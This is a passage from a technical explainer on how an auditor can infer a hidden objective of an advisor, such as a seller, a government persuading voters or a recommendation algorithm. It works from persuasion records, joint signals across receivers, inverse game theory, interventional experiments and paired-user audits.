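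The purchases show only that the threshold is at most 0.75, because customers with a higher threshold wouldn't have bought. An auditor who doesn't know the threshold could choose one to support either conclusion.

Jakobsen recovers both sides' utilities, but only with an unlimited supply of menus. With limited data, even the reverse problem of finding the receivers' preferences when the advisor's are known is an open question, according to Mensch, because the auditor no longer has a fixed list of corners to check.

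### Customers with an unknown prior

An auditor who observes the states can count that 30 percent of products are good, but customers may believe something else. Suppose they think that only 20 percent are good, and the seller knows this. To bring their posterior up to 0.5, it can recommend only a quarter of the bad products:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5.$$

Customers then buy 300 good products and 175 bad ones. An auditor who assumed that customers knew the true share would calculate a posterior of about 63 percent. Because this is well above the customers' 50 percent threshold, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the seller wasn't maximizing sales.

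The auditor can't distinguish these pessimistic customers from well-informed customers with a threshold of 63 percent, because the seller's best scheme is the same for both. Optimistic customers are easier to spot. If they think 40 percent of products are good, the seller can recommend two thirds of the bad ones, and customers lose money on average. The record then fails No Improving Action Switches.

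It may be impossible to learn the customers' prior from an honest advisor's record, because once customers know for certain whether each product is good, their choices no longer depend on what they believed before. This is why Jakobsen can't recover the prior from choices in each state when the advisor and the receivers have the same utility function.

### An advisor with unknown knowledge

The steering seller and the honest advisor whose faulty test passes 3/7 of the bad products produce each combination of state, signal and action with the same probability. No statistical test on these data can therefore tell them apart, however long the record.

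The identified set grows as a result. An advisor that sees only the test results can't sell more than the 600 products that pass, because adding any that failed would push the customers' posterior below 0.5. Selling all 600 is best for the advisor if $g + b > 0$, even if $b$ is negative. The set now covers 180 degrees of directions, up from 135. The auditor therefore can't even rule out that the advisor lost something when customers bought bad products. The honest objective, with $g = 1$ and $b = -1$, lies on the boundary of the new set, and moves inside it if the test passes slightly fewer bad products.

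The same problem arises with any signalling scheme. If receivers respond sensibly to the signals, the record is always consistent with an honest advisor that knew only what its signals conveyed and disclosed all of it. To rule out that explanation, the auditor needs separate evidence of what the advisor knew, such as the test's measured error rate or the advisor's internal estimates. Experiments that vary the products or the customers can also help.

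An advisor's silence can also have more than one explanation. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) studies an advisor that worries about information leaking. The more it worries, the more likely it is to give receivers no information. An auditor who saw only the silence might conclude that the advisor wanted to prevent sales. Even the advisor's choices don't fully reveal which leaks it fears, because several sets of feared leaks can fit the same choices. The paper singles out the largest of these sets.

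### An advisor that may pursue its objective badly

So far, the auditor has assumed that the advisor is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask whether an observer can infer what people want from what they do without knowing how rational they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

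The 3/7 scheme, for example, could come from an advisor that wants sales and pursues them perfectly, one that wants to prevent sales and gets everything backwards, or one that wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer identify the objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function.

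1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to compute it, by running the planner on the reward function.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code produce a trivial explanation, such as a fixed routine with no wants.
3. Trivial explanations are therefore always among the simplest.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the opposite wants are always about as simple as the true ones.

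They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation has to be more complex because it must describe people's particular biases. For instance, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and explain why the effect seems to be weaker for wine.

Additional menus can shrink the identified set of an advisor that chooses optimally, but they don't solve this problem, because the observer can always find a planner that fits the choices from every menu.

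The argument has limits, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann point out. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. They also note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. From this they infer that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that can't be learned from observation alone. They hope that a few such *normative assumptions*, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants. They call one early attempt promising. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic mistakes.

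One assumption of this kind is that the advisor is competent. An auditor can support it with the advisor's work on other tasks where its goal is known. If a firm sets its prices and manages its stock well, and it brings customers exactly to the point where they will buy, it is unlikely to be trying to prevent sales. As Armstrong and Mindermann could point out, this still assumes that competence carries over from one task to another, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming the objective itself.

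Moderate incompetence is harder to rule out. A firm that says it meant to help its customers but had poor software is claiming that its reward function was honest and its planner was faulty. To reject this explanation, an auditor has to examine the software as well as the advice.

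## What only the joint pattern across receivers reveals

An advisor with several receivers can steer what they do as a group even when each receiver's record looks unremarkable on its own. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, point out that different joint schemes can send each receiver the same signals with the same probabilities. To tell such schemes apart, an auditor has to compare the receivers' records of what they were each told on the same occasion.

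### Three voters and two votes

In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) describe a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days. The proposal passes if at least two members approve it. It is good for society with probability 0.3, and each member approves if their own posterior probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The government wants the proposal to pass whether or not it is good.

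Suppose the government brings 1,000 such proposals, of which 300 are good. If all members see the same signal, the committee behaves like the single customer in the product example. The government recommends the 300 good proposals and 300 of the bad ones, so 60 percent of the 1,000 pass.

With private signals, the government tells all three members to approve every good proposal. When a proposal is bad, with probability 9/14 it tells only two randomly chosen members to approve. Otherwise it tells everyone to reject. As a result, 450 of the 700 bad proposals pass, and 75 percent of all proposals pass. Kerman and colleagues suggest doing this with two economists, an honest one who reports to a random member and a partisan one who reports to the other two.

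The 9/14 figure follows from a limit on how often the government can mislead each member. Members follow advice to approve only if at least half of the proposals recommended to them are good, so the government can mislead each member about at most 300 bad proposals, for a total of 900 mistaken approvals. A public signal misleads all three members about each bad proposal, although two approvals are enough to pass it, so only 300 bad proposals pass. If the government misleads only two members about each one, 450 pass.

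In general, with $n$ members, $k$ votes needed and a prior of $p$, the government can pass a share

$$\min\left\{\frac{n+k}{k}\,p,\; 1\right\}$$

of its proposals. In a large electorate with simple majority rule, this comes close to $3p$, or 90 percent in this example. If the vote has to be unanimous, it is $2p$, and private signals gain nothing.

| Scheme | Three approve | Two approve | One approves | None approve | Proposals passed |
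|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 60% |
| Private signals with independent errors | 355 | 220 | 294 | 131 | 58% |
| Private signals to random pairs | 300 | 450 | 0 | 250 | 75% |

Each member's record is the same in all three rows. A member hears "approve" for about 60 percent of proposals, half of which turn out to be good, and every proposal for which it hears "reject" is bad. Testing calibration one member at a time therefore gives the same result for every scheme. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives a more extreme example with seven voters, in which the sender is certain to win the election with private signals but cannot win it with public ones.

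### What the matched records show

Under the pairs scheme, the committee often approves a proposal by two votes to one but never rejects one by that margin. If the members had relied on three studies with independent errors, about 294 proposals would have been rejected two to one. An auditor could notice this pattern without knowing which proposals were good.

With the states, the auditor can also learn what the government knew. A single faulty test that passes 3/7 of bad proposals could explain the public record, just as it could explain the seller's record in the product example, but it could not explain the pairs. The three private signals together always reveal the state, since three approvals mean that the proposal is good and any other number means that it is bad. An advisor can't send signals that jointly contain more information than it has, so the government knew that those 450 proposals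 were bad when it told two members to approve them.

This argument requires that one advisor sent all the signals. Three separate researchers could produce the same record if their errors happened to correlate in this way, without any of them knowing which proposals were bad.

The committee also does worse with the advice than without it, making the right decision on 550 proposals when rejecting everything would get 700 right. Yet each member, looking only at its own record, sees no reason to vote differently.

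A public channel doesn't always protect voters from this kind of steering, because they may want different things. In one of Castiglioni and colleagues' examples, a candidate holds one of three equally likely positions, A, B or C, and each of three voters likes a different one. Under full disclosure, only one voter supports the candidate. The advisor can instead truthfully tell all three voters one position the candidate does not hold. If the announcement is "not B", the voters who like A and C each think there is an even chance that the candidate agrees with them, which is enough to win their votes. The candidate therefore always wins, with two of the three votes.

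### Voters who consider when their vote counts

The 75 percent figure assumes that members vote *sincerely*, as though their own vote decided the result. A member who considered when its vote changes the result would ignore the government's advice. If the proposal is good, all three members approve it, and no single vote changes the result. If it is bad and passes, exactly two members approve it, and either could have stopped it. A member who hears "approve" can therefore change the result only when the proposal is bad, so it should vote against. Economists call this the *swing voter's curse*.

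Kerman and colleagues find the government's best scheme when sincere voting also has to be in each member's interest. Unless the rule is unanimity, this scheme ensures that no member's vote is ever decisive. To get a bad proposal passed, the government therefore tells one more member to approve it than the rule requires. In a committee of three this means telling everyone, so the government is back to 60 percent.

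Larger committees give the government more room to steer the vote. With five members, three votes needed and a prior of 1/3, it can pass 89 percent of proposals if members vote sincerely, 75 percent if they consider when their votes count, and 67 percent if signals are public. An auditor should therefore also look for bad proposals that keep passing with exactly one more vote than needed.

Some members may also approve mistakenly more often than others. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) study votes in which each voter personally loses something by approving, and some lose more than others. Under the best scheme for the advisor, voters who lose less are more likely to support its preferred action when that action is wrong.

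### Forecasts that cannot all be right

The joint pattern sometimes proves that an advisor's forecasts are inaccurate before anyone knows the outcomes. With one receiver, accurate forecasts only have to average to the prior. With two receivers, the forecasts also have to be compatible with each other.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an advisor gives each of two receivers a forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain on half the days and 20 percent on the other half. An auditor compares 1,000 days of forecasts and finds that the receivers got the same number on only 400 days. Both got 80 percent on 200 of those days and 20 percent on the other 200.

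1. If the first receiver's forecasts are accurate, it rained on 400 of the 500 days when it heard "80 percent".
2. If the second receiver's forecasts are accurate, it rained on only 100 of the 500 days when it heard "20 percent".
3. So on at least 300 of the first receiver's 400 rainy days, the second receiver must have heard "80 percent" too.
4. But both heard "80 percent" on only 200 days.

At least one receiver is getting inaccurate forecasts. For instance, if the second receiver's "20 percent" is right, it rained on at most 300, or 60 percent, of the first receiver's "80 percent" days. The auditor has established this without weather reports, which could be useful for forecasts about events that are years away.

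The statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found the general condition for two receivers in 1995, while studying how to combine experts' opinions. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, restate it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two receivers' posteriors, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be any two sets of possible posteriors. Some information could have produced the joint record if and only if, for every choice of these sets,

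$$P(x_1 \in A_1, x_2 \notin A_2) \;\ge\; E[x_1 \mathbf{1}_{x_1 \in A_1}] - E[x_2 \mathbf{1}_{x_2 \in A_2}] \;\ge\; -P(x_1 \notin A_1, x_2 \in A_2).$$

Each expectation counts only cases where the posterior lies in the set, so it equals the share of all days on which it rains and the receiver holds such a posterior. In the example, $A_1$ contains only the posterior 80 percent and $A_2$ only 20 percent. The left side is 0.2 and the middle is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, so the condition fails.

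For pairs of forecasts like these, where each receiver hears $r$ or $1 - r$ equally often, Arieli and colleagues show that the two forecasts must match on at least a fraction $2r - 1$ of days. That means at least 60 percent of days when $r$ is 80 percent, and every day when $r$ is 100 percent. The 100 percent case follows from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, by which people with the same prior must have the same posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge.

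Less confident forecasts can disagree often. Two receivers who are each told either 67 or 33 percent can get opposite forecasts on two thirds of days, and both sets of forecasts can still be accurate. So an auditor who finds an advisor giving two people opposite forecasts on most days has not proved that it misled either of them.

### Three or more receivers

With three receivers, checking every pair isn't enough. Arieli and colleagues derive the full condition by imagining a dealer who trades tickets that pay 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The dealer trades up to one ticket with each receiver, at a price equal to that receiver's forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, each receiver breaks even on average, so the dealer does too. Therefore, if some trading plan would guarantee the dealer an average profit, the forecasts can't all be accurate.

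Let $a_i(x_i)$ be the number of tickets that the dealer sells to receiver $i$ at forecast $x_i$, with a negative number for a purchase. The dealer loses at most 1 on each ticket that it sells without having bought one to cover it. The forecasts can therefore come from accurate information if and only if every trading plan satisfies

$$E\left[\sum_i a_i(x_i)\,x_i - \max\Big\{0, \sum_i a_i(x_i)\Big\}\right] \le 0.$$

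Suppose three receivers get independent forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every pair of receivers passes, but the dealer can still profit by selling to anyone whose forecast is above 2/3 and buying from anyone whose forecast is below 1/3. On average, it collects 2/3 per round and can lose at most 5/9 on uncovered tickets, so its profit is at least 1/9.

Arieli and colleagues prove a similar result for any informative forecasts. Once there are enough receivers, their forecasts can't all have the same distribution and be independent of one another. So if an advisor gives accurate and informative forecasts to a large group, those forecasts must be correlated.

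These conditions apply when the state has two possible values and the receivers share a prior. Arieli and colleagues report that Morris has since extended the dealer's test to any finite number of states.

### What compatible forecasts leave open

A steering advisor can still send compatible forecasts, just as it can send calibrated ones. The government's scheme for the committee passes the compatibility test because every posterior in it is correct.

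An advisor whose receivers each care only about the state and their own action can always do its best at an *extreme point*, which is a pattern of beliefs that is not a mixture of two other compatible patterns. But full disclosure and complete silence are also extreme points, so an auditor cannot identify a steering advisor just by finding its record at one. Arieli and colleagues have no simple description of the other extreme points.

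Some extreme patterns can still be informative. When the chance of rain is 50%, the covariance between two receivers' accurate forecasts can't fall below −1/32. Arieli and colleagues construct a pattern of four pairs of forecasts that reaches this bound. An auditor who found such a pattern would have some reason to suspect that the advisor wanted the receivers to disagree.

Low correlation between the forecasts an advisor gives different clients might still have an innocent explanation. Arieli and colleagues describe a consulting agency that protects its clients' privacy by making it hard for any client to guess what a competitor was told. Such an agency would deliberately make its clients' forecasts less correlated.

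### Choosing among the possible outcomes

Compatibility concerns beliefs. To study actions, economists use the *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, define for receivers whose payoffs may depend on one another's actions. Suppose a scheme recommends the list of actions $a$ in state $\omega$ with probability $\sigma(a \mid \omega)$. Write $a_i$ for receiver $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $v_i$ for receiver $i$'s payoff. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every receiver, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

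$$\sum_{\omega}\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu_0(\omega)\,\sigma(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \omega)\,\bigl[v_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \omega) - v_i(b_i, a_{-i}, \omega)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

This condition means that no receiver could gain by replacing a recommended action with another. If receivers have no other information, the outcomes that meet it are exactly those that some signalling scheme could produce. All three schemes in the table meet the condition if committee members are sincere, but the scheme with random pairs fails it if members consider when their votes count.

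Bergemann and Morris explain in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016) that one can solve an advisor's problem by finding this set and then identifying the outcome in it that the advisor would choose. An auditor can work backwards from that choice to the advisor's objective.

Suppose each member of the sincere committee has a record of 300 correct and 300 mistaken approvals. Between 40 and 75 percent of proposals could pass, depending on how the mistaken approvals overlap. Only 40 percent pass if 100 bad proposals get three mistaken approvals each and the other 600 get one each. A government that gets 75 percent passed has arranged the mistakes to pass as many proposals as possible. A government with a different goal would arrange them differently.

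| What the government wants | How it distributes mistaken approvals |
|---|---|
| A unanimous vote | Three each on 300 bad proposals |
| A majority | Two each on 450 bad proposals |
| At least one vote | One or more on each of the 700 bad proposals |
| As many votes as possible in total | Any distribution of all 900 |

If the government has mixed motives, the auditor can also limit how much it values a unanimous vote relative to a bare majority. Suppose it values a bare majority at 1 and a unanimous vote at $h$. On the bad proposals, using pairs yields 450 and a public signal yields $300h$, so the government chooses pairs only if $h$ is at most 1.5. None of this can be seen from any one member's record. With three members the auditor can check every grouping, but in a large population searching for hidden groups becomes a computational problem.

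Private signals alone are weak evidence of a bad motive. According to Bergemann and Morris, an advisor uses public signals when it wants receivers to act alike and private ones when it wants them to act differently, even if it cares only about their interests. Competing firms, for example, each want to produce more when the others produce less, so as a group they do best when each gets its own noisy signal of demand.

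The auditor also has to know what receivers learned from other sources, because that information limits the outcomes an advisor can bring about. Bergemann and Morris study a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing from a bank that is as likely to be insolvent as solvent. The depositor loses 1 by staying with an insolvent bank, gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent one, and gets 0 by withdrawing. If the depositor has no other information, the regulator can limit withdrawals to 10 percent of the cases in which the bank is insolvent. If the depositor also has a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time, the minimum is 43 percent, even when the regulator knows the tip. An auditor who didn't know about the tip would wrongly conclude that the regulator had made little effort to prevent withdrawals.

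### Recovering objectives from games

*Inverse game theory*, a separate field, also infers objectives from joint behaviour. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, describe the field's central goal as recovering the players' hidden utilities. For an auditor, those utilities are the receivers' payoffs rather than the advisor's.

Many different payoffs often fit the same observed behavior, as they did for a single advisor. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) calls inferring payoffs generally ill-posed when the players are in Nash equilibrium, where each one plays a best response to the others. Researchers can infer more by assuming that players make errors, because the frequency of an error indicates how much payoff the player loses by making it.

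*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two players whose interests are directly opposed. In the paper's model, the probability that a player chooses an action rises exponentially with the action's expected payoff. If a player chooses one action three times as often as another, the difference in expected payoff is $\log 3$ divided by a known parameter $\eta$, which measures how reliably the player picks the better action.

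Each such comparison gives a linear equation. Two players with $m$ and $n$ actions provide $m + n - 2$ equations, and Liao and colleagues prove that the payoffs are unique exactly when these equations determine every unknown parameter. With two actions each, the players provide only two equations for the four entries of the payoff table, so the auditor needs further assumptions about the table's structure. Without them, the method returns a range of payoffs that shrinks towards the full set of possible answers as the record grows.

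Liao and colleagues suggest using their method to audit pricing algorithms. However, it would reveal little about an advisor to those algorithms. The model assumes that the two players randomize independently, so it cannot represent any correlation that an advisor creates between them.

*Inverse correlated equilibrium* does allow for coordination. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes it as finding utilities that make the observed joint play an approximate correlated equilibrium, but these are again the players' utilities. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) does include an advisor, called a mediator, which learns the players' preferences and then steers the players towards the equilibrium it likes best. The mediator's objective is an input to the method.

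No established method seems to exist for recovering the objective of an advisor whose receivers affect one another. The results of Mensch and Jakobsen come closest, but they don't cover such receivers. An auditor could try estimating the receivers' payoffs, working out the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, and then looking for objectives that would make the observed outcome the best in that set. The last step is a problem in inverse optimization, because the conditions that define the set are linear.

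Mistakes about the receivers would carry over into conclusions about the advisor, as with a single customer whose threshold is unknown. Doval and colleagues point out that an analyst who is free to choose both the prior and the payoffs can explain any choices by making everyone indifferent. If an auditor put the committee members' threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would calculate that the government could have passed 97.5 percent of its proposals, and the 75 percent record would look like a lack of effort.

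## Changing the state or the receivers to see how the advice responds

All the tests so far use records the auditor had no part in making. Each record covers one set of circumstances, in which the sales-maximizing seller and the honest advisor with the faulty test may act exactly alike. They would act differently in other circumstances, so an auditor who can change them can find out which of the two it faces.

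*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A faulty test that happens to pass 3/7 of bad products is like the rock, because it would not adjust if its circumstances changed.

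Circumstances also vary on their own, but other things may vary with them. For example, cautious customers may get better advice only because they shop at better stores. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing at random which customers will appear cautious.

### Four things to change

| What the auditor changes | What an honest advisor does | What a steering advisor does |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Follows its best information | Recommends some products that it knows are bad |
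| The receivers | Adapts only as far as their interests require | Recommends as many bad products as the new receivers will tolerate |
| The menu | Keeps disclosing what it knows | Discloses or withholds, depending on what it gains from the new choice |
| The suspected beneficiary's stake | Nothing different | Shifts its advice towards whatever now pays more |

*The state.* The auditor can submit products of known quality, but the seller and the faulty test both let through 3/7 of the bad ones. Submitting products with obvious faults, such as a kettle that leaks, can help tell the two apart. Even a poor test should catch these, while a seller that picks its 3/7 at random would recommend some of them. A more careful seller could pick its 3/7 only from products with hidden faults, if there were enough of them.

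Customers' thresholds and priors determine how many bad products they will tolerate, and a group's size and voting rule can matter too. If the committee of three needed a unanimous vote instead of a majority, the steering government would switch from misleading a pair of members about each of 450 bad proposals to misleading all three about each of 300. An honest government would have no reason to change its advice. An observer could detect the switch only by comparing the members' records.

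*The menu.* A customer who gets a tip from elsewhere has new options, such as buying only if the tip is favourable. Suppose the auditor gives each customer a tip that is right 70 percent of the time, and the seller knows this but can't see the tips. To keep selling to customers with unfavourable tips, the seller must make 70 percent of its recommendations right, so it recommends only 18 percent of bad products instead of 43 percent. It could instead recommend everything and sell only to customers with favourable tips, but it would sell slightly less. An advisor that discloses everything doesn't change its advice, and neither does one that reports the result of the faulty test.

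Jakobsen proves that receivers are indifferent to such tips in every menu if and only if the advisor's utility function agrees with theirs, but in his model the advisor knows the state. Customers of the honest advisor with the faulty test would also gain from a tip, so the auditor should check whether the advice changes as well as whether the tip helps.

*The beneficiary's stake.* The seller with a commission of 10 and a penalty of 12 for each bad sale discloses everything, as an honest advisor would. Changing the customers' thresholds would not expose this seller, because it loses money on a bad sale to any customer. But if the auditor arranged for someone else to pay 4 of the penalty, bad sales would become profitable and the seller would start recommending 3/7 of the bad products.

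### The response curve

In the product example, the most informative of these experiments is to vary the threshold, which the auditor can do by changing the stakes. A customer who gains 1 from a good product and loses $L$ from a bad one has a threshold of $t = L/(1+L)$, so raising the loss from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

For any threshold of at least 0.3, the seller recommends every good product and, by the same calculation that gave 3/7, recommends bad products at the rate

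$$q(t) = \frac{0.3\,(1-t)}{0.7\,t}.$$

| Threshold | Bad products the steering seller recommends | Bad products recommended under full disclosure | Bad products that pass the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0% | 43% |

The seller's advice matches the faulty test's results only at a threshold of 0.5. The honest advisor knows only the test results, so if it reports them, bad products pass at the same rate for every customer. If it turns the results into personal advice, it will tell every customer with a threshold above 0.5 not to buy, since a product that passes is only 50 percent likely to be good. Those customers then miss the good products as well.

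Neither version of the honest advisor could recommend all the good products and only 1/7 of the bad ones, because that requires knowing which of the products that passed the test are bad. The response at a threshold of 0.75 is therefore evidence of what the advisor knew, which the passive record lacked. With this evidence, the auditor can reject the excuse that the advisor recommended bad products by mistake.

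The curve also narrows down the objective. The advisor that loses 1 on each good sale and gains 2 on each bad one matches the sales-maximizing seller at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it needs three good sales for each bad one, so it would rather sell nothing. It follows the curve up to a threshold of 2/3 and then stops giving useful advice.

### Facts that matter only to the advisor

Changing the beneficiary's stake relies on an *exclusion principle*, that advice which serves receivers should not vary with facts that matter only to the advisor. Let $z$ be such a fact, for instance whether a sale earns commission. It does not affect the receivers' payoffs, their prior or what the advisor knows about the state. The best scheme for receivers depends only on those three things, so an honest advisor has no reason to depart from

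$$\pi(s \mid \omega, z) = \pi(s \mid \omega, z') \quad \text{for all } s, \omega, z \text{ and } z'.$$

Suppose products come in red and blue, with 150 good and 350 bad ones of each colour. The auditor arranges for only the red ones to earn commission. Customers track how often recommendations turn out well, but not by colour.

The seller now recommends all 300 good products, including the blue ones, which earn it nothing, because recommending them makes its advice credible. It also recommends 300 bad products, all of them red, which is 86 percent of the bad red products. Half of its 600 recommendations are still right, so a calibration test on the whole record would show no change.

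The auditor should assign the commissions at random. Otherwise colour might matter to customers after all, for example because makers of poor products pay more to get them sold.

A difference in advice is not always harmful. If two products are equally good for a customer, an honest advisor may recommend the one that pays commission. The auditor should check whether the difference leaves customers worse off, as it does when they buy bad red products.

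An advisor may still be steering even if its advice doesn't change. Doubling the commission of a seller that wants only sales doesn't change the advice, because the same scheme is still best for the seller. Nor does cutting the commission seller's penalty from 12 to 11, because the penalty still exceeds the commission of 10.

### Choosing the next experiment

An auditor that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer how much the agent values being in each of $d$ states. Watching the agent in a single environment usually leaves many possible answers.

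Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Some differences never affect behaviour, such as whether rewards are measured in cents or dollars. Others do not affect behaviour in the current environment but would in another, so the observer can detect them by changing the environment.

An observer who can create any environment proceeds as follows.

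1. *Find the best and worst states.* Give the agent a straight choice between two states, for up to $d/2$ pairs at once. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
2. *Place the other states between them.* In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds of the gamble, halving the range of possible values each time.

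If rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, this finds each one to within $\epsilon$ using a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

An auditor could use the same halving method on the commission seller. Suppose the auditor knows the commission is 10 and the penalty is between 10 and 1,000. In each trial, the auditor offers to pay part of the penalty and sees whether the seller starts recommending bad products. Ten trials narrow the penalty to a range of less than 1.

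Few auditors can create any environment they like. When the choice is limited, Amin and Singh propose picking, at each step, the environment that would rule out the most remaining reward functions in the worst case. They prove that if the best possible strategy guarantees some amount of progress in $n$ experiments, this rule guarantees nearly as much in $n$ times a logarithmic factor experiments.

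They also simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 maze, which the observer could change only by adding walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the rule's largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was more than 5.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify what an agent wants, aiming to predict what it would want in new tasks. For an auditor, that would mean predicting what the advisor will recommend after its incentives change.

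Observing an agent in more environments still can't rule out that it is indifferent between all states. Amin and Singh's guarantees also assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, so an auditor could infer the wrong objective if the advisor adapts poorly to a change.

### Which systems can respond

Kenton and colleagues use the contrast between the rock and the firm to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They present this as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to influence it.

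Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right across ice to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25 percent of the time. The mouse changes direction if the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse find out, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

The experimenter can then find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. The mouse stops responding to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

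An auditor can likewise replace the seller's commission with a fixed fee and vary customers' thresholds again. If the advice no longer depends on the threshold, the seller wanted sales only for the commission. If it still does, the seller has some other reason to want sales.

The advisor has to learn of the change, which is a problem when the advisor is a program. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat keeps doing the same thing if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. Most policies trained with reinforcement learning are similar, because they stop adapting once training ends. For such systems, the agent is the training process together with the policy.

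An auditor who changed the commissions of a finished recommendation program might therefore see no response, even if its developers had trained it to maximize commissions. The auditor would have to keep the new commissions in place until the developers retrained the program. But the same program might respond immediately to a change in customers' thresholds if it had learned to treat cautious customers differently.

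Retraining can also reveal influence that a system's design seems to exclude. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop a recommender from pushing users towards extreme views. The proposal rewards the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. If developers build that model from past users' data, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system would still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

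Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their experiments identify which variables are decisions and which are objectives. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If an auditor leaves commissions out of the model, the procedure may label sales as the seller's ultimate objective. The procedure also treats agents with the same utility function as a single agent, so it would not distinguish an honest advisor from its customer.

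*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the approach because its answers depend on how the modeller draws what is essentially the same causal model. It also objects to a yes-or-no definition of agency and proposes a continuous measure instead. A continuous measure would suit advisors that steer only a little.

### Comparing two users who differ in one respect

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, design an audit for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users", such as a rule that medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on a reader's politics. The auditor submits pairs of user profiles, which can be hypothetical, and compares the resulting feeds. The auditor does not need the algorithm's code or any user's personal data.

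From each feed of $m$ items, the auditor estimates $r$ numbers that describe its content, $\tilde\theta$ for one user and $\tilde\theta'$ for the other. The platform fails if

$$(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta')^\top I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta') \;\ge\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon).$$

Here $I$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely one can estimate those numbers from a feed, and $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ is a cut-off from a standard statistical table. For large feeds, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of compliant platforms fail.

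Cen and Shah use an estimator that, under certain conditions, stands in for the "most gullible user", whose decisions depend most on the feed. If this user would decide much the same after either feed, so would everyone else. Cen and Shah therefore don't need to know how users make decisions.

An auditor can use the audit to detect a hidden objective by choosing pairs of users who differ only in a fact that matters to the advisor. Suppose two customers differ only in that one arrived through a link that earns the seller a commission, and the seller recommends 3/7 of bad products to that customer and none to the other. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the seller would fail the audit after about 11 bad products per customer if the observed rates were close to these, although a careful auditor would use more because the guarantee holds only for large samples.

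A platform can sometimes pass the audit without giving up any of its objective. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, the content of each feed follows a bell curve, and the platform's reward depends on the average but not on the spread. Suppose the platform wants the averages of two users' feeds to differ by 1. With 100 items per feed and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the platform fails with a standard deviation of 1 and passes with a standard deviation of 3. Cen and Shah welcome this because it encourages platforms to show more varied content. For an auditor looking for a hidden objective, however, it is a loophole, because the platform still gets the difference it wanted.

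*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops a similar comparison of hypothetical users, which works even if the platform changes its algorithm over time.

### When advice should differ

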